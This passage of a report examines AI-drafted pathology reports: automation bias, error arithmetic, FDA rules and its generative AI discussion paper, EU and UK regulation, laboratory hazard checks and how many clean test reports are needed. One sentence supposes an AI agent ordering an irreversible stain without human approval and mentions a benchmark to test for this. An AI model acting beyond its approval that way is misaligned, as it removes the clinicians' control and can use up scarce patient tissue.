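The argument for AI drafts is that they let pathologists spend more time on the cases that need it. *Duodenal Biopsy Audit* estimates that a system able to recognise normal tissue and coeliac disease could handle about 80% of biopsies from the upper small intestine. In *Potential Role of Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Toxicologic Pathology* (2026), specialists who study the effects of chemicals on tissue broadly agreed that first drafts of study reports are among the most promising uses of AI. They expected the drafts to reduce clerical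 work and leave more time for interpretation. The larynx and lung experiments also support using drafts, since pathologists made fewer mistakes overall with AI.

The case against is that checking a description is a different task from writing one. A pathologist who writes "no invasion" has usually just looked for invasion, but one who reads those words in a fluent draft has to decide to look, with nothing in the text to prompt it. *Augmentation or erosion?* treats the idea that fluent text increases automation bias as plausible but finds no direct test of it. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports both better accuracy and false reliance. These are compatible because a tool can reduce total errors while causing some that the doctor would not have made alone.

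What reaches the patient depends on both the draft and the check:

errors in signed reports = share of drafts with a serious error × share of those errors that the pathologist misses

If 5% of drafts contained a serious error and pathologists missed 40% of those errors, as they did with the six carcinomas the AI missed in the larynx study, 2% of signed reports would contain one, compared with 5% if drafts went directly into reports. Review before signing helps, but it would not make a poor draft safe. Whether 2% is acceptable depends on how often pathologists make serious errors when they write the same reports themselves, and on whether they use the time saved to examine other cases more carefully.

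The ARTICULATE PRO design suggests a safer order of work, in which the pathologist records the diagnosis and the important negative findings before the draft appears, and the software then highlights any disagreement. For the forearm biopsy, the pathologist would record "carcinoma in situ, no invasion, follicle involved" and only then read the generated description. This protects the pathologist's independent judgement but takes time. One of the three hospitals abandoned the locked-report phase after 11 cases because the data entry and compulsory second opinions took too long, although a version for routine use could be much simpler.

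A direct experiment would settle more than further ratings of unedited text. Researchers could have pathologists describe the same slides twice, once from scratch and once by editing a draft with known errors inserted, such as a wrong grade of dysplasia, a missing "no" or a false statement about the specimen's edge. They could count the errors left in the signed reports, including those the pathologists introduced, and time both methods. The cases would need to be ordinary and the inserted errors rare, because people who find a mistake in every third draft soon stop trusting drafts.

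## What regulators and laboratories would require

Even a model that did well in such an experiment could not go straight into use at a US hospital. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) counts software that analyses slide images as a medical device, so a company needs FDA authorisation before selling it for diagnosis. The laboratory then has to check that the software works on its own slides, and a qualified person still has to sign every tissue report.

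### Why software that reads slides is a medical device

In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some clinical decision support software from device regulation. This is software that helps professionals to prevent, diagnose or treat disease. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency issued on 29 January, explains the four criteria that exempt software must meet:

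1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal from a laboratory test or sensor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It gives a health professional recommendations without replacing that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that nobody has to rely mainly on the software.

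Software must meet all four criteria to be exempt. A model that describes a slide fails the first, because the FDA counts pathology scans as medical images, so having a pathologist check the text would not make the model exempt. The guidance is not legally binding, but the criterion about images comes from the Act.

The FDA presentation *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, March 2026) describes software that turns a clinician's own findings into a proposed summary for a radiology or pathology report, with a specific diagnostic recommendation. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and a professional reviews, revises and finalises the text. Software that also analyses the image to produce the findings stays under FDA oversight.

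For the forearm biopsy, a pathologist could therefore type "full-thickness abnormal cells, follicle involved, no invasion" and have a language model turn the notes into sentences. HistoGPT's guided mode would not qualify, because the model still analyzes the slide.

A third kind of software is harder to classify. A text-only model, like the one in the HistoGPT study, can write a typical description of a disease from the diagnosis alone. It analyses no image, but it could state that the hair follicles are free of disease when nobody has checked them. The FDA's example covers software that summarises findings a clinician has recorded, so software that adds findings probably falls outside it. A hospital could easily confuse the two, since both turn a few typed words into a fluent paragraph.

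The College of American Pathologists' *FDA publishes guidance on AI and clinical support software* gives a similar reading of the rules, in which most predictive AI in pathology will stay under FDA oversight, while generative tools that give a single recommendation without analysing images might face less enforcement.

### What the FDA has authorised

The FDA had authorised 51 AI devices in pathology and related fields by 28 April 2026, according to *AI/ML in Digital Pathology and the Software-as-an-IVD Paradigm* (2026) by Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares FDA submissions. Only seven of them analyse whole-slide images. Most of the others classify blood cells or interpret genetic tests. Four of the seven date from 2004 to 2009 and score immunostains. The table shows the other three and a breast cancer product that the FDA cleared in May.

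| Product | Authorised | What it gives the user |
|---|---|---|
| Paige Prostate | September 2021 | The area of a prostate biopsy most likely to contain cancer |
| Ibex Prostate Detect | January 2025 | Alerts and a heatmap of prostate cancer that a pathologist may have missed |
| ArteraAI Prostate | July 2025 | A long-term prognosis for prostate cancer that has not spread |
| ArteraAI Breast | May 2026 | A low or high risk that breast cancer will spread to distant organs within 5 and 10 years |

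None of these products writes a free-text description. The FDA describes Paige Prostate as a supplement to the pathologist's review of the slide. The Ibex software produces alerts and a heatmap, according to CAP Today's *FDA clears Ibex Prostate Detect* (2025). It is almost certainly the product Innolitics lists as Galen Second Read. ArteraAI Breast generates a report for each patient, but according to Innolitics' *ArteraAI Breast*, that report is about a risk score, and a pathologist must first confirm that the slide contains cancer.

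Other clearances in 2026 were for tools that support the pathologist's work. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Clearance to Leica Biosystems' Digital Pathology Products* (2026) covers AI-assisted software that checks scan quality, and the FDA (2026) lists an August clearance for Concentriq AP-Dx, which displays and manages slide images.

A model that can write anything about any tissue would probably need the De Novo route, which the FDA uses for new types of device with low or moderate risk. The regulation that covers Paige Prostate, reproduced on a blog by Discoveries in Health Policy (2026), applies to software that informs the user about the presence, location and characteristics of areas of the image, and a company could argue that a written description gives "characteristics". But the usual route, 510(k) clearance, requires a device to be substantially equivalent to one already on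 sale, and such a model has no close equivalent. Paige Prostate took the De Novo route, and Ibex then used Paige Prostate as the comparison for its own clearance.

Testing would also be demanding. Innolitics says the FDA treats a scan as a stand-in for the physical specimen and groups pathology software with laboratory tests rather than radiology software. Reviewers therefore consider the scanners, the stains, the laboratory's methods and the disagreement among the pathologists who set the reference diagnoses. Paige Prostate's authorisation specifies the scanners, and adding a new one typically requires more validation. A free-text model for many organs would multiply that work.

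The nearest authorised product may be in radiology. *How Far Away are AI-Generated Pathology Reports?* (2026), an AI-written post on the blog Discoveries in Health Policy, reports that the FDA cleared DeepHealth Breast Ultrasound in July 2026. The software finds and characterises lesions, then writes the findings and impression of a report, and a radiologist makes the final assessment. The company tested it with 16 radiologists and reported 8% higher sensitivity and 37% shorter reading times. The software describes features such as a lesion's shape and margin in radiology's standard terms, so it is closer to the 2022 caption template than to HistoGPT.

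Several generative products have a breakthrough device designation, which gives a company closer contact with the FDA during development but does not allow it to sell the product. Modella AI announced one in January 2025 for PathChat DX, a version of the pathology chatbot PathChat. *Techcyte Integrates Modella AI's PathChat™ into Fusion Research Platform* (BioPharma Boardroom) describes PathChat DX as for research use only. In radiology, *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods* (Palmer, 2026) reported two designations for software that drafts chest X-ray reports, one of which went to Aidoc (2026). *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) announced another in November for draft radiology reports.

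### The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, published on 18 August 2026, is a discussion paper, not draft or final guidance. The agency states that it is not proposing a policy change or telling companies what evidence to submit, and that it has not addressed whether its existing legal powers cover the paper's ideas. It asked 26 questions and took comments until 19 October. Until the FDA does more, the existing device rules apply to a company with a report-writing model.

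The first idea is to place each function of a product on a grid. One axis is the severity of the harm if someone relies on a wrong output, from limited to severe. The other is what the software does. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, lists its four levels, shown here with invented examples from pathology:

| Activity | Example |
|---|---|
| Gives information without directing action | Describes the cells in the epidermis |
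| Gives information that directs action | Reports carcinoma at the specimen's edge and advises removing more tissue |
| Acts under a professional's supervision | Orders a CK7 stain once a pathologist approves |
| Acts autonomously | Orders the stain by itself |

The boundaries between the levels are gradual. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the FDA considers that an output becomes more directive as it becomes more specific and personal, even if it avoids words such as "recommend". Adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive. By that reasoning, a diagnosis of squamous cell carcinoma in situ directs action even without an instruction, because the dermatologist will treat the lesion. A line such as "AI-generated, please verify" would probably do little to lower the risk.

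Hall Render also notes the FDA's concern about diagnostic functions whose users may be unable to tell whether the output is correct. A dermatologist who reads "no invasion of the dermis" in a report is in that position because she doesn't have the slide, whereas a pathologist who reads it in a draft can check it against the slide. The same output is therefore riskier when it goes directly into the report.

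#### Testing a product like a trainee doctor

Regulators have traditionally tested software on a representative sample of its inputs and outputs. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the FDA's view that a generative device may have too many possible inputs and outputs for this to be practical. The agency is considering an approach modelled loosely on how doctors train and qualify. A company would first run benchmarks covering the skills the product needs, then confirm the results in real or realistic clinical conditions. It would test the finished product as hospitals will use it, not the underlying model alone.

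Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) sets out ten benchmark elements. Several match weaknesses of the pathology models:

- Calibration: false confidence on contested questions counts as a safety failure. REG 2025 models gave definite subtypes where the reference diagnosis was tentative.
- Measurement: the device should handle numbers correctly. Some REG 2025 models had the problem of numeric hallucination.
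- Reproducibility: the device should give consistent answers over repeated runs. HistoGPT's reports on the same case could differ.

For the clinical step, the FDA lists five methods: testing on past cases, running the product silently alongside normal care, using trained actors as patients, having clinicians judge real cases, and running a prospective study. Silent running suits pathology well. The model would describe each day's biopsies, but nobody treating the patients would see the text. Researchers could then compare it with the signed reports. But signed reports often omit minor findings, so someone would have to look at the slide again whenever the text and the report differed.

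Whether a product passes could depend on what it is compared with. For text with no single right answer, the FDA suggests using either the consensus of a panel of clinicians or the performance of a median clinician. On breast atypia, pathologists matched the expert panel in only about half of readings, so a model that matched it in 60% would look poor against the panel and good against the median pathologist. The median standard is a fairer test of the model, but it would also let a product repeat today's level of disagreement in many more reports.

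#### Monitoring, foundation models and agents

The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale if the company monitors it more closely afterwards. Companies could repeat the benchmarks, have independent clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and watch for declining performance. Innolitics, which sells regulatory services to the companies that would benefit, strongly supports this tradeoff, arguing that a study before launch tests one frozen version while monitoring catches failures nobody predicted. Lenz points out that the FDA has suggested similar tradeoffs before but has been reluctant to make them in practice, and that some of the monitoring ideas may need new legal powers.

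The argument for monitoring is weaker in pathology than in many other fields, because errors can stay hidden for a long time. If a generated report omits a small melanoma and the pathologist misses it too, the first sign may be a recurrence years later. Monitoring would have to include re-reading slides, because complaints and corrected reports would not reveal the worst errors.

Many products depend on a foundation model, a general-purpose model that another company built and can change. For example, an update to GPT-4 could change the merged HistoGPT reports even if HistoGPT itself stayed the same. The FDA suggests that suppliers could voluntarily file confidential information with it, such as the source of the training data, known failures, results for different patient groups and commitments to announce updates. Device companies could then refer to the file in their applications. The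 file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and suppliers may see little reason to submit one.

None of the slide-searching systems can order a stain yet. If one could, its orders might use up a small biopsy, because staining can require cutting more sections. One of the proposed benchmark elements would test whether an AI agent stops for human approval before an irreversible step.

Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists what the FDA has left open, including how much evidence each position on the grid would require and how the grid relates to the three legal classes of device. The law firm expects formal policy could take months or years. For AI devices in general, the FDA published a discussion paper in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and its main guidance followed years later. Until the FDA issues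 formal policy on generative AI, it sets policy through its decisions on individual products, so the first clearance of a report-drafting product could matter more to pathology than the discussion paper.

### Europe and the United Kingdom

In the European Union, software that analyses tissue slides for diagnosis falls under the In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation (IVDR). Software for diagnosing cancer belongs to class C, the second highest of four risk classes, so an independent assessor called a notified body must approve it before it goes on sale. Under certain conditions, hospitals may build and use their own software without that assessment.

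The EU's AI Act adds duties for AI in products that a notified body must assess, including human oversight, record keeping and risk management. These duties were due to start in August 2027 for medical products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a delay of up to a year. The human oversight requirement does not by itself rule out direct entry into reports, because oversight could mean monitoring a system's results instead of checking each sentence.

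Great Britain has its own rules, the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, and also accepts products with the European CE mark. A CE mark for one use does not cover another, so a hospital with CE-marked prostate software that produces heatmaps cannot assume the mark also covers a feature that writes descriptions.

European certification may already have allowed a form of direct entry in radiology. *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026), a short trade article, describes a September 2026 certificate that lets Vara's software report normal breast screening examinations in 32 countries without a radiologist's review. These details need to be confirmed against the certificate. A normal mammogram report contains little beyond the finding that there is no sign of cancer, so the software mostly makes one yes-or-no decision. The closest equivalent in pathology would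 be clearing ordinary stomach biopsies, as Dippel and colleagues proposed, a much narrower task than describing whatever a slide contains.

### What a laboratory would check

An authorised product may not work in every laboratory, because stains and scanners differ. For whole-slide imaging, the College of American Pathologists recommends that each laboratory test at least 60 cases and investigate if a pathologist's diagnoses from the scan and the glass slide agree in fewer than 95% of them. This test compares a pathologist's own diagnoses, so passing it does not show that a model's descriptions are accurate.

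A laboratory that wanted to use generated descriptions would need checks for each way in which they can cause harm. This table applies that approach to the forearm biopsy:

| Hazard | Example | Check | Who performs it | How a failure would be noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented finding | "Tumour cells invade the dermis" when none do | Compare each positive statement with the region of the slide it cites | Pathologist, before signing | A second reader disagrees, or further surgery finds no invasive cancer |
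| Omitted finding | A small basal cell carcinoma at one edge goes unmentioned | Examine the whole slide and record findings before opening the draft; run a detector for unusual tissue | Pathologist, supported by software | The lesion grows back or a later biopsy shows it, perhaps after years |
| Wrong side or wrong patient | The report names the right forearm, or describes another patient's slide | Match the barcodes on slide, block and request form; copy the site from the form so that the model never writes it | Laboratory computer system and staff | The system blocks the report, or the dermatologist finds no lesion at that site |
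| Wrong number | A clear margin of 0.2 mm becomes 2 mm | Measure with separate software and insert the result; show the measured line on the slide | Software, then pathologist | The two measurements differ, or the value is impossible for the specimen |
| Overconfident diagnosis | "Squamous cell carcinoma in situ" before the stains that would exclude Paget disease | Compare stated certainty with final diagnoses; require a list of remaining alternatives | Manufacturer before sale, laboratory on its own cases | An addendum with the stain results changes the diagnosis |
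| Drift after an update | A new version calls more actinic keratoses carcinoma | Run the same set of local cases through the old and new versions before switching | Manufacturer and laboratory | The share of each diagnosis shifts, or corrections increase |

Software can do much of the checking for wrong patients, wrong numbers and drift, for example by matching barcodes. The main check for invented and omitted findings is a pathologist looking at the slide, and direct entry removes that step. A detector for unusual tissue could catch some omissions but not all. Using the AI text as a draft keeps the pathologist's check, but automation bias weakens it, so in the table the pathologist records findings first.

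The laboratory also needs to know when a product has been updated. Hall Render advises organisations to review their contracts for control over versions, notice of updates, audit rights and incident plans. ArteraAI Breast has a predetermined change control plan, according to the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026). Such a plan lets a company make certain changes that the FDA has agreed to in advance, without a new submission. Hall Render notes that changes to generative products may be hard to specify in advance.

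Reviewing a sample of reports detects drift slowly. Suppose a second pathologist re-reads 50 random cases a month, and an update raises the rate of serious errors from 1% to 3%. The expected number of errors in the sample would rise from 0.5 to 1.5 a month, which is hard to distinguish from chance. Over six months the expected totals are 3 and 9. If the laboratory investigated whenever it found seven or more, it would detect the change about 80% of the time, with roughly a 3% chance of a false alarm. By then the worse version would have been in use for half a year, so comparing the versions before switching matters more.

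### How many clean reports are enough

A laboratory or regulator could ask for a run of test reports without a serious error. The formula used earlier for the rating studies gives the highest error rate p still compatible with n clean reports, and taking logarithms of both sides simplifies it:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. With 300 clean reports, the limit is about 3/300, or 1%. If the true rate were 0.9%, 300 reports in a row would still be clean about 7% of the time, so such a run cannot rule out a rate of about 1%.

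The table applies this limit to a hypothetical laboratory that issues 20,000 reports a year and whose pathologists miss 40% of the errors in drafts, the same share as in the larynx study.

| Clean test reports | Highest likely error rate, direct entry | Serious errors a year | Highest likely error rate, drafts | Serious errors a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 1,000 | 2% | 400 |
| 300 | 1% | 200 | 0.4% | 80 |
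| 3,000 | 0.1% | 20 | 0.04% | 8 |

A hospital that tested 60 cases, as it would for a scanner, could not rule out as many as 1,000 serious errors a year under direct entry, though the real number could be much lower. If the AI wrote only drafts, 1,200 reports without a serious error would be enough to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 signed reports, compared with 3,000 under direct entry.

The lower figure for drafts is based on pathologists missing 40% of the errors, an estimate from one small experiment. If they missed 80%, the hospital would need 2,400 clean drafts. It could avoid relying on that estimate by testing the signed reports, but then it would need 3,000 clean ones again.

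With no errors in n reports, the upper 95% confidence limit on the error rate is about 3/n. One error raises it to about 4.7/n, or 1.6% for 300 reports. The limit is valid only if the reports are a random sample of the laboratory's real cases, including the equivocal ones that REG 2025 excluded. It also applies only to the error rate averaged over all cases. If 1% of the biopsies were melanomas, an error-free run of 3,000 would include only about 30 of them, so the error rate on melanomas could still be as high as about 10%.

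The PolyPath raters found serious errors in human reports too, so zero errors may be a stricter standard than pathologists meet. A fair test would mix generated and human reports and have the same reviewers check both against the slides without knowing which was which.

At five minutes a case, one pathologist would need 250 hours to check 3,000 reports, and a second reader would double the total. The result would apply only to the version of the model tested. If the supplier updated the model four times a year, the laboratory would need 1,000 hours of checking a year with a single reader, or it would have to check fewer cases and accept a weaker limit on the error rate.
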